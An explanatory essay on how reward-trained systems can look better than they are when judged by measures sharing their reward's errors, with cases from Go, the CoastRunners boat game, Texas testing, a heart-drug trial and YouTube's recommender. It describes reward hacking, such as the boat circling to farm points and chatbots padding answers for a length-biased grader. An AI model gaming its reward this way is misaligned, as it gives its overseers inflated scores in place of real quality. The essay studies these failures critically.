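# When reward-trained systems are judged by the measure they were trained on

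## Reward, yardstick and goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries something and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The method became well known through board games and video games. Companies later applied it to recommender systems, which pick the next video or post for a user, then to chatbots, and then to the "reasoning" models that work through mathematics and code.

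Developers have usually defended these moves by citing a measured gain, such as longer viewing times, a judge's preference for the new answers, or a higher benchmark score. In many cases the measure was the reward itself or something closely related to it. Such a gain could mean that the system got better at what people wanted from it, or only that training raised the number it was designed to raise.

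Researchers call the program being trained the policy. It produces an output (a move, a recommendation, an answer), partly at random so that it tries different things. In a game, the rules determine the output's score. In mathematics, a short program may compare the answer with a stored one. For chatbots, the score can come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from preference judgements to score outputs, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The algorithm shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring outputs and repeats the process, often millions of times. Nobody has to show the policy a correct answer to copy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, presents this as a great advantage, because expert examples are expensive and may limit performance.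 However, training does not push the policy towards anything the reward leaves out.

The goal is what the people who run or use a system want from it. Goals such as giving useful answers tend to be hard to measure, so developers work with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The reward is usually a proxy, and so is the yardstick, the measure by which people judge the system after training. A reward framing is the claim that doing the job in some domain consists of raising a given score, for instance that recommending videos well means raising watch time. This claim is much narrower than the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising some reward. Self-validation means judging a system by a yardstick that shares the errors or omissions of its reward.

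The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the gap between reward and goal precisely, using two functions. r\*(x, y) is how good the output y to the input x really is by the developers' standards, which nobody observes directly, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy reward. The developers have misspecified the reward whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*. The size of the numbers doesn't matter under this definition, so a reward can give 1,000 points to the better of two answers and 3 to the worse without being misspecified. A reward that scores a polished wrong answer just above a clumsy right one is misspecified because it reverses their order.

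### Go and a boat race

In Go the two rankings agree. AlphaGo Zero's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as determined by the rules of the game. The program started from random play and learned only by playing itself, completing 4.9 million games in about three days. DeepMind then judged it by whether it won. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues report that after a longer run with a larger network, it beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the method was extended to chess, with a reward of 0 for a draw. The resulting program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish.

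Reward and yardstick are the same thing here and nobody need mind, because winning is also the goal. A less direct yardstick could have done harm. The AlphaGo Zero team trained another network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, and played much worse. Had DeepMind judged by resemblance to experts, which sounds like a sensible outside check, it would have kept the weaker player. (The happy match does depend on what people want. A company that needs a program to teach beginners has a different goal, and a player that crushes every pupil does not meet it.)

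CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players want to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company's researchers trained with those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

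The points were both the reward and the yardstick. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. Someone who saw only the benchmark score would have concluded that the program raced better than people do, a mistake they would have avoided by watching the boat for a minute.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to an objective because learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end. Shaping can change which strategy is best, as it did in CoastRunners. "Potential-based" shaping is a known remedy. Roughly, the boat would gain points for progress along the course and lose them for slipping back, so a full circle would earn nothing. This works if the designer already knows what counts as progress, which is easy to know in a boat race.

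### What a rising score can support

When a score rises after training, people make three claims of very different strength. The weakest, the optimisation claim, is that training raised the score its designers meant it to raise. The carry-over claim is that the gain also appears on a measure whose errors are separate from those of the reward. The framing claim is that raising this score is a good statement of the goal. In CoastRunners, the optimisation claim was true but the framing claim was false.

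School testing, an example from outside computing, separates all three. In the 1990s Texas students had to pass a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to graduate. The results also counted in the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals, so in effect the state had made the test score a reward for its schools. The optimisation claim held, because scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that had no consequences for students or teachers. Between 1994 and 1998 fourth-grade reading in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of students, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Some of the improvement therefore carried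 over, but the NAEP gain was well under half the size of the state-test gain. Reading scores also rose across the country in those years, so Texas's testing system may not have caused all of the NAEP gain.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2009) calls this pattern test score inflation and finds it in several states with quite different tests. It has persisted in a milder form. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use results from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that state tests overstate the NAEP trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They also estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two trends, so states with larger gains on their own tests tend to have larger gains on NAEP. Dismissing the state results as mere gaming would therefore discard good information. Some of the gap may also come from legitimate differences in what the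 tests cover.

None of this settles the framing claim, because a second reading test cannot show whether a reading score is a good statement of what schools are for. Klein and colleagues note that the school day has a fixed length, so time spent preparing for the test comes out of other subjects. Texas pupils could have gained as much on NAEP as on the state test while learning less history.

### How far reward and yardstick overlap

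Overlap comes in degrees. Four are worth telling apart, from the closest to the most distant:

1. The same score: a search engine sorts its results with an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs), and the same AI judge then grades the sorted results.
2. The same kind of score on new inputs: Texas set fresh questions every year, in nearly the same format and with similar content.
3. A different score from the same source: a team tunes a translation program with one learned quality metric and evaluates it with another that learned from similar data.
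4. An outcome measured independently: people who had no part in tuning the search engine grade its results.

When the practice is stated plainly, hardly anyone defends judging a system by the score it was trained on. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the relevant documents are defined as the top ten that a certain search formula returns, so that formula gets a perfect score.

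The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test a program on new inputs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the field as depending on one simple trick, splitting the data into a training set and a test set. The split guards against memorising, because a program that has only stored the answers to its training questions will fail on new ones. But the same scoring rule applies to both sets, so any fault in the rule affects both. If a grader gives extra marks for length, a chatbot trained on that grader learns to pad its answers, and the padding earns extra marks again on a thousand fresh questions. The held-out test has worked as designed, since it has shown that the padding generalises. Likewise, on a new course with reappearing targets, the boat would have gone in circles again and still earned an excellent score.

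A benchmark with fresh questions still needs an argument that its score measures the right thing, and that argument is often weak or missing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity, and nearly all had at least one weakness.

Go has the opposite problem. The score is sound, but the inputs, which in Go are the opponents, were too narrow. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won by luring KataGo into mishandling stones that form a ring. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly trained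 attacker still won 56 percent of its games against the updated version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. KataGo's win rate had only ever measured its play against the opponents tried so far. More varied inputs are the right remedy for this kind of fault, but they don't fix the padded answers.

Switching to a different score from the same source is common practice, and it rests on the seldom-stated assumption that the two scores have nothing in common except their agreement with human judgement. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on machine translation in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They trained three translation models, each on examples that a different automatic metric had rated as good. The model trained on XCOMET's selections scored highest on another version of XCOMET that had not been used for selection. On each of the seven metrics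 outside the XCOMET family, one of the other two models came first. Selecting examples did score better than drawing them at random on most metrics, so the improvement was probably genuine, but the scores could not show which model was best.

Many current projects only partly separate the reward from the yardstick. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, built its reward model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to judge the result, expressly to avoid circularity. It also compared the reward model with human annotations on 100 samples and found high agreement. These precautions are better than most, but two models from the same company, Anthropic, may still share tastes, and agreement on a sample of answers does not guarantee agreement on the answers that a policy finds after long training against the reward.

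An independent outcome doesn't have to be perfect. NAEP has its own faults, but it is useful because they are unlikely to be the ones Texas schools had spent four years learning to exploit. Using human raters doesn't guarantee independence either. If human raters supplied the preferences behind the reward and similar raters grade the finished system, a shared bias toward confident prose will affect both the reward and the grades. The amount that a shared error adds to a measured gain can be calculated.

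### Goodhart's law, and why nobody notices

The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart stated that any pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The law applies to proxies, so the popular version, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, is too strong if taken literally. Winning is the target in Go and remains a good measure of winning.

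Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail. Choosing whatever scores highest also selects for lucky errors in the score. Every imperfect proxy has this problem. Strong selection can also push a system into extreme conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In CoastRunners, for example, points and racing presumably go together among players who head for the finish, but not in the lagoon. Someone may also act on the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades, or other people with their own aims may exploit it, as in the story of the colonial bounty on cobras that led people to breed them.

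*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of the proxy becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong compared with how often outputs are exceptionally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance, as measured by a stronger reward model.

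Those researchers could see the decline because they could check the stronger model, which training had not touched. With only the original reward model, they would have had a favourable score and no reason to stop. Goodhart's law says that a proxy and a goal can diverge under pressure. Self-validation is the further problem of checking the results with that same proxy, so that nobody notices the divergence.

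*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of reports, warns that circular judging can happen by accident when a system and its judge share an underlying language model or merely have similar prompts. The similarity between training and evaluation tools also makes it easy. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same task, grading text, but that the two research communities barely read each other's work. Citations between the fields make up less than 10 percent of the total. Gehrmann wants them to share methods but says one kind of tool cannot replace the other.

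Self-validation can mislead even when optimising the proxy improves a system. Dietz and colleagues used Umbrela, an AI judge of relevance, to re-sort the results of the search systems entered in a 2024 competition. By human grading, this improved performance somewhat. When Umbrela also did the grading, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grading. Anyone who saw only Umbrela's scores would have thought the problem nearly solved. After the re-sorting, Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the earlier rate.

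## How shared errors inflate a measured gain

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. An answer's true quality is V, its reward is P = V + E, and its yardstick score is Q = V + F, where E and F are the errors of the two scores. V, E and F are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are independent of V. The covariance of the errors, cov(E, F), can vary. It is 1 if the two errors are identical on every answer and 0 if they are unrelated.

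P has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77, which puts the winning answer's reward at 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Half of the variance in P comes from quality and half from error, so on average half of that 2.50 is quality and half is luck. The real gain is therefore 1.25. The yardstick registers the real gain in full, plus whatever part of the lucky error F shares with E:

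gain in Q = 1.77 × (1 + cov(E, F)) / 1.41

| Yardstick | cov(E, F) | Gain on the yardstick | Real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reward itself | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| A related score | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| A score with independent errors | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The independent yardstick is no more accurate than the other two, but its errors played no part in choosing the winner.

An inflated gain can also put methods in the wrong order. A rival method might raise quality by 1.5 without using the reward. The related score would show a gain of 1.5 for the rival and 1.87 for the reward-picked answers, so it would rank the worse method first. Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between the real and measured gains. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the real gain grows to 2.29 and the related score shows 3.44.

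### How much error AI judges share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65.

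A value of 0.65 in the formula would mean that the yardstick overstates the real gain by 65 percent. That is probably too high, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, both models will seem to have erred in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that independent noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

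*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a firmer standard of truth, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine AI judges from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), to convert this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

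Neither correlation is exactly the covariance in the model, since Kohli's, for instance, counts two judges as erring together even if they give different wrong answers. But zero covariance looks like a poor default assumption for two language models. Better models may not help, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. According to Gehrmann, the people who build rewards and metrics keep running into the same pitfalls, such as spurious correlations, which is a likely reason for the two to overlap.

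Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect the shared part of the error by comparing the judges' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. Suppose every judge gives extra marks for confident prose. The scores would look the same whether confidence made the answers better or all the judges were wrong about it. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, and averaging already removes those.

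Outside evidence can be hard to get. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, both kept out of the panel. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge therefore measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, but the scores alone were not enough to tell which.

The harm that shared error does in training depends on more than its amount. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's wrong rankings are harmless, or even helpful, when an algorithm improves a policy step by step. Measures of accuracy that took this into account usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. Picking the best of 16 is much simpler than training, so the model's figures are best read as showing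 only the direction of the bias.

### Heavy tails and other ways to fail

Bell curves have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of financial returns, occasionally produce enormous values. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, the calculation's result that half of any gain in the reward is real no longer holds.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model optimisation as keeping only the outputs whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, the average quality of the remaining outputs keeps rising, without limit if quality has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality eventually returns to its starting level, because a very high score is then almost certainly due to one very large error, and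 such errors are equally likely in good and bad outputs.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random number of points, in the thousands, to its reward. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one triggers the bug is less than 2 percent, and the real gain stays close to 1.25. With 5,000, the chance is more than 99 percent, and the winner is usually an answer of about average quality. The improvement looks huge when measured by the reward but almost disappears when measured without the bug, so independence matters far more here than it did with bell curves.

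Developers often penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot guarantee a good outcome when the error is heavy-tailed. An answer that wrongly receives a million points needs to appear only once in 100,000 replies to add 10 points to the average reward, and such a rare change increases KL divergence very little. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but training may not find it. They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. A direct search for text that would fool one of them found only small increases in reward.

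Light-tailed error can still stop quality from improving if the size of the error depends on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but noisy about middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs, because error can raise only their scores. They give the limit as average quality. It should be one standard deviation above average, but either way quality stops improving while the score keeps climbing. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why quality fell under heavy optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy also determines whether the weak or strong form of Goodhart's law holds.

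The 16-answer model contains only one of the kinds of proxy failure that Manheim and Garrabrant name, regressional Goodhart, which is the selection of lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes". In the model, that means believing only half of the winner's score. This discount corrects the estimate if the developer knows how large the errors are, but it doesn't change which answer wins.

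In extremal Goodhart, the proxy fails under extreme conditions, as in the CoastRunners lagoon. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases, or the measuring device may fail, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In causal Goodhart, someone changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of padded answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length itself. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims, as with the cobra breeders.

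A second measure can fail to reveal a causal failure if the same intervention also raises it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who drills general test-taking skills. Scores could then rise on two quite different tests, and comparing them would not reveal how little the pupils had learned about the subject.

### When the goal includes something neither score measures

We now take the goal to be V + U instead of V alone, where U is everything else people want that neither the reward nor the yardstick measures. In the Texas schools, V might be reading and U the rest of the curriculum, and the choice would be among 16 possible timetables instead of 16 answers. Because the school day has a fixed length, U tends to be low where V is high. We assume that U has a variance of 4 and a covariance with V of −1.2, and that it is independent of both errors.

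Picking the best of 16 by P still raises V by 1.25, but it also lowers U by 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.50, so the goal falls by 0.25. The independent yardstick rises by 1.25, which correctly measures the change in V. More accurate scores would lower the goal further. A reward that measured V perfectly would raise V by 1.77 and lower the goal by 0.35.

Leaving part of the goal out of the measure isn't always harmful. If U had no connection with V, the goal would rise by the full 1.25, and in this model it rises whenever the covariance is above −1. The goal falls when the unmeasured part declines faster than the measured part improves. A yardstick with independent errors can test the carry-over claim but not the framing claim, because it doesn't measure U. Test designers use the term "construct validity" for whether a score captures what it is supposed to capture.

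### Heartbeats and survival

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, because waiting for deaths takes years and thousands of patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths, which nobody yet knew.

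Before the trial proper, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989 had shown suppression on a portable heart recorder and been randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew which. Of those 1,727 patients, 1,455 were in the comparison of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo, according to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The rest were in a comparison involving a third drug, moricizine.

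The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 percent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5 percent) on placebo. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The optimisation claim was almost certain to hold, because only patients whose premature beats the drugs had suppressed could enter the comparison. Measurement error did not cause the failure, since a second heart recorder from another company, read by other doctors, would also have shown the suppression. The drugs affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not measure. The link between beats and deaths was real, but it came from observing patients, so doctors could not infer from it what would happen if they suppressed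 the beats with these drugs.

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias. It is less clear how far the result applies to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines applied it to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data. It also notes that relatively few of the trial's patients had had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed.

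### Prentice's criterion

In the month that the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. The working version has two conditions. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome, and the risk of the outcome, given a patient's surrogate history, must be the same whichever treatment the patient received:

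λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate history, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve the prediction. Premature beats failed this test. If risk had depended only on the beats, and fewer beats had meant less risk, the drugs would have saved lives.

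One difficulty is that the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, which rules out any relevant side effect. Defining the surrogate can also be difficult. Prentice considers using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths when comparing screening programmes. The category must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk once diagnosed. Broadening the category makes the second requirement harder to meet.

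Checking the condition requires data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, so someone must first run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. A small trial that finds no leftover effect of treatment may have missed it. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are not straightforward to verify and that they match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead.

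A surrogate's validity also depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure readings might work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but be useless for judging a drug that lowers cholesterol. Prentice accepted that good evidence for one treatment can extend to closely related ones, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea of surrogates. He cited a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all differed between the groups, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected.

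Much the same applies to a reward model or an AI judge, because training a policy to raise the scores it receives from them is a new treatment. Evaluators have to measure the goal again on the new policy's outputs, or have a good argument that the training changed nothing relevant to the goal that the score misses.

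## YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender and watch time

YouTube tests changes to its recommender on real viewers, so it can measure what a new policy does, but it still has to decide what to count. Until 2012 it mostly counted clicks. According to YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the suggestions on the homepage and beside the player depended on how many clicks a video received, which the company compared to recommending a TV show because many people had flipped past it. In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the leading signal for these suggestions, and it did the same for search in October.

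Clicks were an obviously flawed measure. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, describes a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on a promising thumbnail, finds a fan talking in a bedroom, and then tries another video of the same sort. A system that counts clicks would record each disappointing video as a success, while one that counts watch time would credit each with only a few seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the real highlights.

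When YouTube brought in watch time, views immediately fell by 20 percent and viewing time rose, so the change was a failure by the old measure but a success by the new one. YouTube summed up the search experiment as "less clicking, more watching", which is the expected result of rewarding watching over clicking. The figures were evidence that the optimisation worked, but the case for the new reward rested on the argument about misleading thumbnails. That argument was a good reason to prefer time to clicks, but a much weaker reason to treat time as the goal. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube went further and treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also mentioned the extra revenue. Watch time then grew by 50 percent a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

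### How the recommender learns

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement-learning program that Google added to YouTube's recommender. The program is one of many that select candidates from millions of videos. A separate ranking model then orders the candidates for the viewer.

The program's picture of a viewer, called the state, is a list of numbers s that a neural network updates after each thing the viewer does. An action is a video to recommend. Each video a has its own list of numbers v, and the policy gives it the probability

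π(a | s) = exp(s · v_a / T) / Σ exp(s · v_a′ / T)

where the sum runs over all the videos and T, normally 1, controls how random the choice is. The better a video's numbers match the viewer's, the more likely the program is to pick it.

A video that the viewer doesn't click earns a reward of zero. Otherwise the reward reflects "different user activities". Chen and colleagues give no formula for it, but they name clicks and watch time as signs of satisfaction. The stated aim is the user's "long term satisfaction", but the program adds up rewards over only the next 4 to 10 hours. A video that starts a long evening of viewing therefore gets credit for the evening. REINFORCE, the training algorithm, then makes the system more likely to recommend each video in proportion to that video's total.

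Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could play itself millions of times, a recommender has to learn mostly from logs of what earlier versions and other recommenders on the site showed. Chen and colleagues simulate the resulting problem using ten items with rewards of 1 to 10 and an old system that shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A system trained directly on the logs recommends each item with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best and worst items therefore each have a probability of 10/220, or 4.5 percent.

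The off-policy correction multiplies each logged example by π(a | s) / β(a | s), where β is the estimated probability that the old systems would have shown that video. Videos that the old systems rarely showed count for more, and in the simulation the policy settles on the best item. The weights can become very large, so the researchers cap them at e³, about 20, to prevent a few lucky clicks on rarely shown videos from dominating the training.

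Another correction deals with the fact that viewers see a page of suggestions. If the program draws K videos independently, a given video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training for that probability instead of π multiplies each update by

λ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, this factor is close to 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks. For a video with π = 0.2, which already has a 97 percent chance of appearing on the page, it is 0.56. At π = 0.5 it is almost zero. So training stops promoting a video that is almost certain to appear, and other good videos can become more likely to appear. The derivation assumes that a viewer uses at most one video per page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others shown with it.

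### The live experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the parts one after another over several days each, concentrating on ViewTime, the time users spent watching.

| Change | ViewTime | Videos viewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on data from randomised recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

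In the randomisation test, 5 percent of users received recommendations drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, and their behaviour was used to train the model that served them. Another 5 percent received the most probable videos from a model trained without that data. The 0.07 percent gain in watch time is tiny, but it came from a small amount of exploration.

In later tests of the settings, returning K to 1, which removes the top-K correction, reduced ViewTime by 0.66 percent, and loosening the cap on the weights reduced it by 0.52 percent. Each successful change became part of the control for the next experiment, so the gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. They also don't show how reinforcement learning compares with whatever YouTube used before it.

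The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the videos the old model nominated most often. People watched 0.53 percent more videos, but their total watch time stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that users were "getting more enjoyment".

A wider choice of videos could well be more enjoyable. But the same figures mean that people spent about half a percent less time on each video, which could equally be because they gave up on poor suggestions sooner. In 2012 YouTube had celebrated the opposite combination, fewer views and more time. And if more views mean more enjoyment, the top-K correction, which lowered the number of videos viewed, should count as a small loss of enjoyment. Chen and colleagues instead present it as a better experience because ViewTime went up. With two measures and no rule fixed in advance for choosing between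 them, almost any result except a fall in both can be described as an improvement. Asking viewers whether they were enjoying themselves more would have been a better test.

### What the A/B test proves

The 0.85 percent increase in ViewTime is solid evidence that the top-K correction caused people to spend more time watching YouTube. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference too large for chance comes from the change under test and not from, say, a holiday or a popular new series. ViewTime is also a record of what people did, unlike the opinion of an AI judge. The result is a stronger finding than a higher score on the logs would have been, because a lucky error in the training data could raise that score but would not make new viewers watch for longer.

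The control and the test model used the same reward function. The experiment compared two ways of raising a score, so no result could have shown that the score was a bad measure. If some viewers stay up too late watching videos and regret it the next morning, those hours still count as a gain under both a reward based on watching and ViewTime. A better optimiser will produce more of them, and the A/B test will correctly measure the increase. ViewTime is closely related to the reward, though not identical, and randomising the users does not separate the two.

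An A/B test will also miss the effect of a new reward if it gradually changes what creators produce. Both groups in the test choose from the same stock of videos, so the change reaches both. In 2012 YouTube had already heard from creators who were making their videos shorter to improve retention, and from others who were making them longer to collect watch time.

### Surveys become rewards

YouTube concluded that watch time alone was not a sufficient measure. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most people don't answer, a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Arab News reports that YouTube began using a satisfaction measure from a huge ongoing survey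 to choose which videos to promote, hoping to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large recommender at Google where users answered about 2 percent of satisfaction surveys, and answered more often when they were satisfied. The researchers trained a separate model to predict who would answer, and gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. Within limits, an answer from someone with a 1 percent chance of responding counted twice as much as one from someone with a 2 percent chance. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall, though it rose slightly among the users who answered most often. The method can only correct for differences in response rate that the separate model can predict.

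In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) included predicted satisfaction in the reward of a REINFORCE recommender. They had found, in more than two million interactions with survey answers, that people who watched or read the same share of an item often rated it very differently. Their reward is engagement multiplied by the predicted probability that the user was satisfied, or zero if that probability is below 0.75. If engagement is measured in minutes, ten minutes on an item gives a reward of 9 when the probability is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.7.

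Unlike the experiments of Chen and colleagues, this one compared two rewards, because the control group's recommender used engagement alone. It ran for over a month. "Satisfied engagement" rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. However, the satisfaction part of these metrics also came from a model that predicted survey answers. That model differed in design and inputs from the one used in the reward, which made the evaluation more independent, but both relied on survey answers. The researchers suspect that one version of their reward worked better because its training objective was closer to that of the evaluation model. If they are right, some of the gain came from the similarity between the two models.

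The outcomes users reported directly are more convincing. Five-star answers rose by 0.48 percent, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 percent. Likes rose by 0.53 percent, dislikes fell by 1.11 percent and dismissals fell by 3.03 percent. None of these last three measures had gone into the satisfaction model, so the improvement seems to have carried over beyond what the model was built on. The results are also evidence against the older approach of rewarding engagement alone, which had missed something users could report when asked.

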